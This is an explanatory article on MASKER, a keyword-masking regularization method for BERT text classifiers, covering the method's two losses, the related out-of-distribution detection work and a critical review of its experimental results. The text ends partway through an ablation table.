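# MASKER: masked keyword regularization for text classifiers, from Jinwoo Shin's group at KAIST

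## What problem does MASKER address, and what had the group done before?

MASKER (masked keyword regularization) is a method for training text classifiers, which sort documents into fixed categories such as news topics or positive and negative reviews. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can come to rely on a few keywords and make little use of the rest of the document, called the context. MASKER discourages this by penalizing the classifier during training for failing to guess hidden keywords from the words around them, and for making confident predictions when most of the context is missing.

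*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Seung Jun Moon and Sangwoo Mo contributed equally, and their co-authors were Kimin Lee, Jaeho Lee and Jinwoo Shin. Four of the five were at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Kimin Lee had done the work there before moving to the University of California, Berkeley. South Korea's Defense Acquisition Program Administration and Agency for Defense Development funded the research through a defence grant, but the test material is civilian, mostly reviews, newsgroup posts and news. The stated aim is "reliability", by which Moon and colleagues mean that a classifier should handle texts unlike its training data. They make no claim about AI risk.

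### How a language model becomes a classifier

MASKER starts from a pre-trained language model. The usual choice at the time was BERT, a neural network from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on a great deal of unlabelled text by hiding random words and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. After this training, the network can turn any document into lists of numbers called embeddings, with one for each word or word fragment and one for the whole document.

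To get a classifier, a developer adds a single output layer on top of the document embedding and goes on training with labelled examples. This stage is fine-tuning. The output layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top}f(x)+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^{\top}f(x)+b_{c'})}$$

Here $x$ is the document, $f(x)$ is its embedding, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are weights that the output layer learns for class $c$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Ordinary ("vanilla") fine-tuning uses only this loss. Because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability, fine-tuning does little to make the classifier use anything beyond a single word if that word is enough to identify the class in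 the training data.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar texts

A softmax classifier must divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so a classifier of newsgroup posts will assign even a cake recipe to a newsgroup. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes or sources in the training data, so that the system can flag them instead of labelling them.

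The simplest detector uses the classifier's output. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used the highest softmax probability as a confidence score. Correctly classified examples tended to score higher than misclassified or OOD examples, so a detector can accept every input above some threshold and flag the rest. Moon and colleagues also use the classifier's highest output as their confidence score.

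A stricter threshold misses fewer outliers but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually report a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution texts that the detector accepts against the share of OOD texts that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUROC equals the chance that a random in-distribution text gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD text. Suppose two in-distribution texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two OOD texts score 0.7 and 0.3. The in-distribution text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Even with a high AUROC, the user still has to find a workable threshold.

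Classifiers can also have difficulty with texts from a new source, even when the same labels apply. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative food reviews should also work on film reviews, since both contain praise and complaint. Keeping accuracy across such a change is called cross-domain generalization. Whether a text counts as OOD or cross-domain depends on the classifier's task. Moon and colleagues use IMDB, a collection of film reviews, in both roles. A newsgroup topic classifier should flag these reviews as outliers, while a sentiment classifier trained on food reviews should label them correctly.

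Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared pre-trained models with older text models on seven datasets. The pre-trained models lost substantially less accuracy when the texts changed. They were also better at detecting OOD examples, a task on which many of the older models did worse than chance. Moon and colleagues accept that finding but argue that the remaining weakness is serious. Their baseline results support this argument. A BERT classifier trained on food reviews with vanilla fine-tuning got about 96% of new food reviews right but only 77% of IMDB reviews.

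### The "Apple" example and the keyword counts

They attribute the weakness to over-reliance on keywords, and illustrate it with a made-up topic classifier that has a class called "Apple", for the company. A typical training text recounts how Steve Jobs returned to Apple in the late 1990s and introduced the iPod, iPhone and iPad. If most texts in the class contain the word "Apple", the classifier can predict the class from that word alone.

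Two further examples show how a classifier that relies on the keyword "Apple" can go wrong. It would be too confident about "I ate an apple this morning", which has nothing to do with the company and which a reliable classifier should treat as out-of-distribution (OOD). It would not be confident enough about a sentence reporting Tim Cook's forecast that the tablet market would overtake the PC market. That sentence belongs under "Apple" but doesn't contain the word, and the name "Tim Cook" doesn't occur in the training texts, so the classifier would have to use the remaining words, such as those about tablets and PCs.

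This is an illustration, not an experiment. As evidence that real datasets have the same structure, Moon and colleagues measured how often the keywords of one class appear in the texts of another. To find the keywords, they fine-tuned models in the ordinary way and picked the words that received the most attention (weights inside the network that govern how much each word contributes to the document embedding). They did this for Amazon product reviews in 50 classes and for three sentiment datasets: IMDB, SST-2 (short passages from film reviews), and Fine Food (food reviews).

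Keywords help a classifier label its training data correctly because each one appears mostly in a single training class. But classes the classifier has never seen can contain the same keywords. For instance, reviews in the Amazon class "Autos" contain the same keywords as those in "Iron", so a classifier that was trained on "Iron" and relies on that class's keywords could assign a car-accessory review to "Iron" with high confidence.

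Across the three sentiment datasets, classes with the same sentiment share some keywords, but some keywords of negative IMDB reviews also occur in positive food reviews. A word that signals a bad film can be harmless or even welcome in a description of food, so a classifier that relies on keywords learned in one domain will sometimes get the label backwards in another.

These counts show that ordinary datasets contain keywords that could mislead a classifier, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Moon and colleagues report selected pairs of classes that illustrate the problem and give no overall rate of overlap, and a high attention weight is only a proxy for what drives a prediction. The claim that over-reliance on keywords causes the errors is an inference, which can be tested by checking whether errors fall when training discourages that reliance.

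### Keywords as shortcuts

Keywords can act as shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of reliance on shortcuts, and pointed to related observations in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. Researchers had already found shortcuts in several language tasks, including question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Moon and colleagues believed they were the first to describe reliance on keywords as a shortcut in text classification.

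Keywords are often good evidence for classifying a text. One that mentions Apple three times is probably about the company. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut can help accuracy on familiar data but hurts it on unexpected inputs. Deleting the keywords would throw away information, so the aim has to be a classifier that also uses the context. The group also wanted a method that, unlike most earlier techniques, doesn't require someone to list the shortcuts in advance.

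### Earlier work from Shin's group

Members of the group had studied both outliers and shortcuts before, in papers that ran their experiments on images.

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), Lee, Lee and colleagues set out to cure overconfidence during training. Networks that read handwritten digits, they noted, often assign 91% probability to random noise. Their remedy trains the classifier to give near-uniform predictions, an equal probability for every class, on outliers that a second network generates. The loss for the classifier is

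$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}(y)\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy on training data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on an outlier is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this divergence.

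The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. Trained with photographs of house numbers as the outliers, a classifier of everyday objects detected other house numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But on pictures of scenes, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC fell from 40.7% to 34.8%. The generator is therefore designed to produce images just outside the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, using the generator raised the share of scene pictures detected from 14.0% to 39.1%.

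*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee, Lee and colleagues, the same four authors, needs no retraining at all. It takes a finished classifier and replaces the softmax confidence with a distance, measured among the network's internal features. For each class $c$ the method computes the average feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of the training examples, and for all classes together a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how the features spread around those averages. The confidence score for an input $x$ is then

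$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)$$

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Deviations are divided by the spread of the training examples, so they count for more in directions where the examples hardly vary. An outlier can lie deep inside the region that softmax assigns to a class but far from every class average, and it then gets high softmax confidence but a low Mahalanobis score. On a network trained on small photographs of objects, with house numbers as outliers, the plain score raised AUROC from 89.9% to 93.9%. Adjusting each input slightly and combining scores from several layers raised it to 99.1%. MASKER does not use this score.

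*CSI* (2020), by Tack, Mo and colleagues, makes its outliers from the training images. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. CSI adds rotated copies and treats them as different images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes each of these shifted samples as out-of-distribution relative to its original.

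How the network is trained to treat rotated copies strongly affects detection. Tack and colleagues trained detectors on one class of objects at a time. The average AUROC was 87.9% without rotation, 76.5% when the network learned to match rotated copies to the originals, and 94.3% when it learned to push them apart. The best alteration depends on the data. For images of textures, which look much the same whichever way up they are, rotation made detection worse and adding noise worked better.

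*Learning from Failure* (2020), by Nam, Cha and colleagues, is the group's earlier work on shortcuts. Its standard example is a set of pictures in which boats are the only objects shown against water, so a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the boats. The method trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours easy examples, which exaggerates the shortcut. The second gives extra weight to the examples on which the first does badly.

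The method relies on the observations that a misleading feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and that the network learns such a feature early in training. Nam and colleagues tested the method on digits whose colour matched the correct answer in 99.5% of the training images. It raised accuracy from 35% to 63% on a test set where colour gave no clue. The method needs some training examples that go against the shortcut, because it works by giving them more weight.

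MASKER is linked more directly to some of these papers than to others. It cites *CSI*, which Mo co-wrote, and *Learning from Failure*, which Jaeho Lee co-wrote. It cites neither of the two papers led by Kimin Lee, although *CSI* cites both. The connection to those two rests on shared authors, Kimin Lee and Shin, and in the case of the 2017 paper on a matching loss. Both methods penalize confidence using the same divergence from the uniform distribution, but MASKER applies it to training documents with most of their context hidden, while the 2017 method used generated images. The shared loss is weaker evidence of a connection because penalties on confident predictions were also in use elsewhere. Moon and colleagues cite a 2017 workshop paper on such penalties by Gabriel Pereyra and co-authors, and Kimin Lee and colleagues had mentioned the same work as a similar loss with a different purpose.

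## How does MASKER train a classifier to use context?

MASKER trains a classifier in two rounds. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model such as BERT with cross-entropy alone. Moon and colleagues expect this classifier to rely too much on keywords, and they use it to identify those words. The developer scores every word in the training set by the attention it receives from the classifier, then keeps the 10 × C words with the highest scores, where C is the number of classes. A sentiment task with two classes has 20 keywords, and the full set of 50 Amazon product classes has 500.

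The second round keeps this list fixed and adds the two penalties to the usual cross-entropy on whole documents, one for missed keywords and one for confidence without context. The only human input is the class labels, which ordinary fine-tuning also needs.

A "word" here is a token, one of the roughly 30,000 words and word fragments in BERT's vocabulary, so an uncommon word can consist of several tokens.

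### Choosing the keywords

Moon and colleagues offer two ways of scoring words. The frequency-based score is cheaper, because it needs no trained classifier. It is a version of TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure that is high for words that are common in one document and absent from most others. They join all the training texts of class $c$ into one long document $X_c$, and give each word $t$ the score

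$$s^{\text{freq}}(t)=\max_{c}\;\mathrm{tf}(t,X_c)\cdot\mathrm{idf}(t,D)$$

$$\mathrm{tf}(t,X)=0.5+0.5\,\frac{n_{t,X}}{\max_{t'}n_{t',X}},\qquad \mathrm{idf}(t,D)=\log\frac{C}{\text{number of classes whose texts contain }t}$$

where $D$ is the collection of long documents and $n_{t,X}$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $X$. The term frequency compares a word's count with that of the most common word in the class.

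This score often selects uninformative words that occur in only one class. In the Amazon reviews it selected "305" and "forerunner", probably from the name of a running watch, the Garmin Forerunner 305. The formula makes such choices likely because the term frequency never falls below 0.5. With 50 classes, a word that occurs once in a single class scores at least 0.5 × ln 50 = 1.96, while a word that occurs in eight or more classes scores at most 1 × ln(50/8) = 1.83, however frequent it is. Frequency matters mainly among words that occur in a single class, so "305" presumably appeared many times in the watch reviews.

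With two classes, the score fails almost completely. Any word that occurs in both classes has an inverse document frequency of ln(2/2) = 0, so "excellent" scores zero if even one negative review contains it. In a large collection of reviews, nearly every ordinary word of praise or complaint will occur at least once in each class, so the words with nonzero scores will mostly be names and unusual words.

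The attention-based score uses the classifier from the first round:

$$s^{\text{attn}}(t)=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{1}{n_{t,x}}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(t_i=t)\,\frac{a_i}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $T$ is the length of document $x$, and $a_i$ is the attention from the document embedding to the word in position $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 at positions where $t$ occurs and 0 elsewhere. The attention values in a document add up to 1, so a word that receives all the attention has a value of 1, while 100 words that share it equally have 0.01 each. Dividing by $\lVert a\rVert$, the Euclidean norm of the attention vector, raises the shared values to 0.1 and leaves the concentrated value at 1, which reduces the ratio between them from 100 to 10.

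Dividing by $n_{t,x}$ averages over repetitions, so appearing five times in the same review doesn't directly raise a word's score. But the score sums these averages over all documents, which favours common words. A word with an average value of 0.05 in 1,000 documents scores 50, while a word with 0.8 in 20 documents scores 16. This helps explain why the attention-based score chose more general words, such as "watch" and "chips". Moon and colleagues preferred the attention-based score because it gave better results, although researchers dispute how well attention shows what drives a prediction.

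Shin's group also tried taking an equal number of keywords from each class. A single ranking across all classes worked better, but it can leave some classes without their own keywords.

### Guessing the hidden keywords

The network in the second round has two output layers on top of the same embeddings. A document classifier predicts the class from the document embedding, and a token classifier predicts the word at each position from that position's embedding.

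Masked keyword reconstruction (MKR) uses the token classifier. It hides each keyword in a document with probability $p=0.5$, which gives a masked document $\tilde{x}$, and adds up the cross-entropy over the hidden positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MKR}}=\sum_{i\in\text{hidden}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\left(f_{\text{tok}}(\tilde{x})_i,\,v_i\right)$$

Here $f_{\text{tok}}$ is the token classifier and $v_i$ is the original word at position $i$. Moon and colleagues give the example "Love this monitor with a big screen", in which the keywords are "monitor" and "screen". MKR hides both keywords a quarter of the time, one of them half the time, and neither the remaining quarter. If it hides both, and the token classifier gives "monitor" a probability of 0.3 and "screen" 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 = 1.71. To lower it, the network has to use the remaining words, such as "big". When only one keyword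 is hidden, the network can also use the other as a clue, so it relies less on the surrounding context.

The exercise comes from BERT's pre-training, in which Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of tokens at random and trained the network to predict them. Many of those tokens are words like "the" or "with", which a network can often guess from grammar. MKR has the network predict only the words that the first-round classifier relied on most.

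Moon and colleagues also tried a simpler design, which hides the keywords and trains the document classifier to predict the correct class without them. It did worse than reconstruction. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that predicting a class takes very little information. If "monitor" is hidden, the classifier can rely on another single word, perhaps a brand name, and still get the class right. Predicting the exact missing word requires more detailed use of the surrounding text.

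MKR has no effect on texts that contain no keywords, because there is nothing to reconstruct. This could be a real weakness in sentiment tasks, where only 20 keywords are used for the whole training set and some texts are very short.

### Lowering confidence when context is missing

Masked entropy regularization (MER) works on the document classifier. It leaves every keyword in place and hides each context word with probability $q=0.9$. The loss measures how far the prediction for the resulting fragment $\hat{x}$ is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$:

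$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MER}}=\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}(y)\,\|\,f_{\text{doc}}(\hat{x})\right)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log\frac{1/C}{P(y=c\mid\hat{x})}$$

The monitor sentence has five context words. MER hides all five 59% of the time, leaving "monitor", "screen" and a row of blanks. Imagine a classifier with only two classes, monitors and headphones. If it puts the fragment under monitors with probability 0.9, the loss is

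$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=0.51$$

The penalty is 1.61 for a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) and zero for (0.5, 0.5). It grows without limit as the probability of either class approaches zero. If the two distributions were swapped, the divergence could never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the order Moon and colleagues chose penalizes near-certain predictions much more heavily.

MER uses the uniform-prediction loss from the 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues, but it makes its outliers from the training texts, so it needs no second network to generate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that outliers close to the training data are the most useful, and illustrated this with two clusters of points on a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a wide area, the classifier remained overconfident near the clusters. When they drew 100 outliers from a smaller area around the clusters,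 it was confident only at the clusters. MER's fragments are close to the training data in a similar sense, because they contain the words that the first-round classifier associates with its classes.

In another respect, the fragments are unlike real documents, since a real review doesn't consist of two nouns and five blanks. Moon and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that MER doesn't lower accuracy on complete documents because it penalizes confidence only on unrealistic fragments. But a classifier could learn to give uniform predictions whenever it sees many blanks, and still rely on keywords in ordinary text, which has no blanks. Devlin and colleagues had met a related problem with BERT, whose mask symbol appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning. To reduce the mismatch, they replaced only 80% of the selected tokens with the symbol, swapped 10% for random tokens and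 left 10% unchanged. In the published illustration of MASKER, the symbol replaces every hidden word.

### Combining the losses

MKR and MER each address one of the two ways in which the imaginary "Apple" classifier goes wrong. MER addresses the sentence about eating an apple for breakfast, because it teaches the classifier that a keyword without supporting context is not enough for a confident prediction. It can't teach the classifier to use context, because it removes most of the context from the input. MKR does teach this, so it addresses the sentence about Tim Cook and the tablet market, where the classifier must rely on context alone. But MKR trains the token classifier and the shared embeddings, and it doesn't stop the document classifier from basing its prediction on a keyword alone.

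The total loss is a weighted sum, in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties:

$$\text{total loss}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MKR}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MER}}$$

Moon and colleagues set both weights to 0.001 for OOD detection. For cross-domain tests, they keep the MKR weight at 0.001 but reduce the MER weight to 0.0001, reasoning that penalizing confidence helps reliability more than accuracy. However, their published code includes an example command for training MASKER on a quarter of the Amazon classes, an OOD detection setting, with an MER weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the value stated in the paper.

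Because their weights are small, the two penalties contribute little to the total loss early in training. Suppose the classifier gives the complete monitor review a probability of 0.9 for the correct class, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.105. With the MKR loss of 1.71 and the MER loss of 0.51 from above, the total is 0.105 + 0.0017 + 0.0005, so the penalties make up about 2% of it. Later, when the probability of the correct class reaches 0.999, the cross-entropy falls to 0.001, and penalties of the same size would outweigh it. Much of MASKER's influence may therefore come after the classifier has learned to label its training data.

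Moon and colleagues train BERT with MASKER for six to eight passes through the data, against three or four for vanilla fine-tuning. They also halve the learning rate for the embedding layers, because updating those layers directly can make training unstable. The three losses need three versions of each document (complete, without keywords and without most of the context). Including the first round of training, MASKER processes about seven times as many documents as vanilla fine-tuning. The finished classifier takes no more compute to run, because it reads ordinary documents and doesn't use the token classifier.

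### The 1-vs-rest output layer

Moon and colleagues usually combine MASKER with a change to the document classifier itself. Instead of a softmax layer, which can't reject every class at once, they use a 1-vs-rest classifier, which has a separate yes-or-no score for each class. The layer comes from *DOC* (2017), by Shu, Xu and Liu, a system for sorting documents into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none. Each class has its own sigmoid function, which turns a raw score $d_c$ into a probability between 0 and 1:

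$$p_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_c}}$$

For each class $c$, training treats the documents of that class as positive examples and all other documents as negative ones, then sums the losses over all classes. The probabilities don't have to sum to one. If a document has raw scores of −3 and −5 for two classes, softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The sigmoids give 0.05 and 0.01, so the classifier can reject both classes. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) also describes this kind of layer as a natural way to represent "none of the above".

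DOC rejects a document when every probability is below the threshold for its class. In one test, Shu and colleagues trained on five of the 20 newsgroups and tested on all 20, counting rejection as a sixth class. With a threshold of 0.5 for every class, DOC reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 75.9 out of 100, averaged over the six classes. OpenMax, a softmax-based method with a rejection option, scored 35.7. MASKER uses DOC's sigmoid layer without the thresholds and takes the highest sigmoid output as its confidence score.

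Moon and colleagues give only the general formula for MER and don't explain how they adapt it to this layer. The loss compares a prediction with the uniform distribution, which assumes probabilities that sum to one, and separate sigmoid outputs generally don't. One option would be to rescale the outputs to sum to one, but then (0.9, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.05) would both become (0.5, 0.5) and give zero loss, even though the highest output, which serves as the confidence score, is 0.9 in one case and 0.05 in the other. Another option would be to train every output towards a fixed low value, which would reduce the confidence score directly.

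*SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) discusses the underlying weakness without mentioning MASKER. A 1-vs-rest classifier that uses its highest output as its confidence can give a high score even when two classes are equally likely. *SLOVA* instead multiplies the probability of each class by the probability that every other class is wrong. Outputs of (0.9, 0.9) then give a confidence of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while (0.9, 0.05) gives 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

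MER can't be applied to regression, where the model predicts a number, because there are no classes over which a prediction could be uniform. One task in the MASKER experiments is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, which is regression, so Moon and colleagues used only MKR for it.

### One fixed list of keywords

Both penalties depend on a keyword list that Moon and colleagues make once, from the first-round classifier. The list doesn't change if the second-round classifier starts relying on other words. MER would treat those words as context and hide most of them, and MKR would never train the classifier to predict them. The same list also applies to the whole dataset, so "monitor" counts as a keyword in every review that contains it, including a review of a cable that mentions a monitor in passing.

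A more basic limitation is that a high score doesn't show whether a word is misleading. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), Wang and Culotta give the example of "Spielberg", which tends to occur in positive film reviews although the name expresses no praise. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a BERT sentiment classifier gives high attention both to "Spielberg" and to "good", which does express a positive opinion. Attention scores therefore tend to select both words, and MASKER treats them alike.

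Telling genuine words from spurious ones requires further information. Wang and Culotta train a separate word classifier on examples that people labelled genuine or spurious, while the 2021 method compares datasets from different sources. MASKER needs neither kind of data, both of which can be expensive to collect, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023).

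MASKER reduces the problem by leaving keywords in the complete documents, where using them still helps the classifier lower its cross-entropy loss. The classifier can still use "good" as evidence when the rest of the review supports it. Very short texts are harder to handle, because a two-word review such as "Good film" should be labeled positive but looks much like the fragments on which MER trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions.

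## What did the authors' experiments show?

MASKER beat vanilla fine-tuning in nearly every test Moon and colleagues ran, by margins ranging from a fraction of a point to 14 points. Their ablations, which add the parts of the method one at a time, show less clearly how much of the gain comes from the keywords.

### Models, datasets and baselines

They applied MASKER to three pre-trained models: BERT, RoBERTa (the same architecture, trained on about ten times as much text) and ALBERT (a lighter variant of BERT).

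For OOD detection, the researchers trained classifiers on either 20 Newsgroups, which has about 1,000 posts on each of 20 topics, or Amazon reviews, with 1,000 for each of 50 product classes. The outliers came from the other of these two collections, Reuters news stories, and the reviews in IMDB, SST-2 and Fine Food. In a second set of tests, the researchers left some classes of a collection out of training and used those as outliers. The cross-domain tests covered sentiment, natural language inference and sentence similarity.

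The main baseline is vanilla fine-tuning. Another is the residual ensemble from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer. This method trains a deliberately biased model, then trains the real classifier to fit what the biased one leaves unexplained. Moon and colleagues trained their biased model on a subsample of documents that contain keywords. They also ran three older methods to show how hard the tasks are: DOC, OpenMax and the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the familiar texts without negative examples.

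Most results are averages of three runs. The ablations use five, and the language inference results come from a single run.

### Detecting unfamiliar texts

When the outliers came from a different collection, MASKER had the highest AUROC in all 30 comparisons (ten pairs of datasets with three models each). On average, it beat vanilla fine-tuning by 4.8 points for BERT, 3.9 for ALBERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa.

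Moon and colleagues highlight their result for 20 Newsgroups with SST-2 film reviews as outliers, where MASKER raised BERT's AUROC from 87.0% to 98.6%. It also cut the equal error rate from 18.9% to 5.1%. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags familiar texts as often as it wrongly accepts outliers.

This is BERT's largest gain, and its baseline was weak. Vanilla BERT did slightly worse on this pair than DOC, a 2017 method without a pre-trained language model, which got 88.1%. Vanilla RoBERTa already had 94.7%, and MASKER raised it to 98.2%. The residual ensemble reached 97.0% with BERT, so an existing method already gave most of the improvement. The residual ensemble was less dependable on other pairs, and it often did worse than vanilla BERT when Amazon reviews were the familiar texts.

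Telling newsgroup posts from short film reviews is also an easy task. Moon and colleagues did not strip the headers from the posts, so a detector may have been able to tell them apart by format alone. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used the Mahalanobis score with a RoBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned, and got an AUROC of 100% on the same pair of datasets. With ordinary fine-tuning and the same score they got 98.1%, about what MASKER achieved with RoBERTa. The two groups' set-ups differ in other ways, but a classifier evidently doesn't need to have learned to use context to get a near-perfect result on this pair.

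Outliers from held-out classes are harder to detect because they share the format and much of the vocabulary of the familiar texts. Uppaal and colleagues found that the untuned model lost its advantage on news stories from held-out categories. Its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 55.0% there, compared with 87.7% after fine-tuning. This setting is also closer to the problem that motivated MASKER, in which unseen classes share keywords with familiar ones.

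MASKER's gains here were mostly smaller. With half the classes held out, Moon and colleagues report that BERT's AUROC rose from 82.4% to 83.0% on Newsgroups and from 75.4% to 77.7% on Amazon, where the equal error rate fell only from 28.9% to 27.9%. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.3 and 1.2 points for the BERT classifiers, so the 0.6-point gain on Newsgroups could be chance. The best result came from training on a quarter of the Amazon classes, where AUROC rose from 78.5% to 85.5%.

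One of the published OOD scores is uncertain. For Newsgroups with Amazon reviews as outliers, the main results give BERT with MASKER 87.0%, but the appendix gives 96.8%. The main results also give vanilla BERT 85.4% on this pair, and both 85.4% and 87.0% appear in the appendix for a different test, in which 10% of the newsgroups are familiar and the rest are outliers. That looks like a copying error in the main results, and the equal error rate of 8.3% in the appendix fits the higher score better. But RoBERTa and ALBERT with MASKER got only 87.2% and 89.4% on this pair, which are closer to the lower score. The version that Moon and colleagues published at AAAI gives 87.0% and has no appendix, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

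### Sentiment in new domains

On the sentiment tests, MASKER again had the best score in all 18 cross-domain comparisons. The gains were largest for classifiers trained on food reviews. With BERT, MASKER raised their accuracy from 67.6% to 80.0% on SST-2 and from 77.3% to 85.6% on IMDB. The residual ensemble hardly helped on SST-2 (67.8%) and achieved about half of MASKER's gain on IMDB (81.1%).

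MASKER helped less when BERT was trained on film reviews, adding 0.7 to 2.7 points, because vanilla fine-tuning already carried over well to other datasets. Two of these gains shrink to less than one point against an earlier baseline from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose settings the MASKER experiments follow. Their vanilla BERT of the same size got 87.5% when trained on one film-review dataset, SST-2, and tested on another, IMDB, and 87.6% in the other direction. Moon and colleagues report 85.7% and 85.9% for vanilla BERT, and 88.4% and 88.1% with MASKER.

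MASKER hardly changed accuracy on familiar texts. With BERT, accuracy stayed at 93.5% on IMDB and 96.5% on Fine Food, and fell from 90.4% to 90.1% on Newsgroups and from 70.8% to 70.0% on Amazon. The largest drop in any classification task was 1.1 points, for BERT trained on half of the Amazon classes. This supports the claim that MASKER does little harm to accuracy in ordinary use.

Moon and colleagues also looked for signs that MASKER changed what the classifier relies on. They trained on food reviews, tested on SST-2 and listed the ten words that received the most attention. Vanilla BERT's list included "moonlight", while MASKER's included sentiment words such as "astonishing". The comparison fits their explanation but covers only a few words from one pair of datasets. They also tried a more direct intervention, training the classifier to spread its attention evenly, but this reduced both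 classification accuracy and OOD detection.

### Language inference and sentence similarity

The language inference classifiers were trained on transcribed telephone conversations and tested on sentence pairs from letters and face-to-face conversations. MASKER raised BERT's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.4% on letters and from 77.5% to 78.5% on face-to-face conversations. It also improved the accuracy of RoBERTa and ALBERT on both.

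These are the weakest results in the paper, because each comes from one run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) examined 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT and found that models with similar test scores can differ widely in how they generalize. Given that variation, one of the MASKER results looks odd. ALBERT scored 86.8% on face-to-face speech, more than four points above its score on the telephone conversations it had trained on. The BERT baseline also seems low. Hendrycks and colleagues got 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech with vanilla BERT, both higher than the scores for BERT with MASKER.

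The score in the similarity task is the correlation between the model's ratings and the reference ratings. The sentences come from two sources of captions (MSRvid and Images) and two of news text (Headlines and MSRpar). The researchers trained three models on each source and tested them on the other three sources, which gave 36 comparisons. MASKER raised the score in 32 of them, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two.

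Both falls were for RoBERTa trained on Headlines. Its correlation dropped from 93.3% to 90.3% on MSRvid, from 75.5% to 70.9% on MSRpar, and by 2.5 points on Headlines itself. Moon and colleagues report these figures only in the appendix. The main results cover models trained on the two caption sets, and none of those models got worse in a new domain.

The similarity results are also useful because they don't involve the change from softmax to a 1-vs-rest output layer, which complicates most of the other comparisons. The task has no classes to predict, and MASKER used only the keyword reconstruction loss (MKR).

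### How much the output layer contributes

In the main classification results, vanilla BERT has a softmax output layer and MASKER has a 1-vs-rest layer, so they differ in more than the added losses. The example commands that Moon and colleagues published with their code also use softmax for the residual ensemble, so its comparison with MASKER probably has the same flaw.

The ablations separate the effects of the two changes. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test treats texts from a quarter of the Amazon classes as familiar and texts from the rest as outliers. The table shows its results alongside those of the two sentiment tests with the largest gains. All figures are percentages for BERT.

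| Output layer | Keywords chosen by | Added loss | Amazon, AUROC | Fine Food → SST-2, accuracy | Fine Food → IMDB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | None | 78.5 | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| 1-vs-rest | – | None | 80.6 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| 1-vs-rest | Random | MKR | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| 1-vs-rest | Random | MER | 81.5 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
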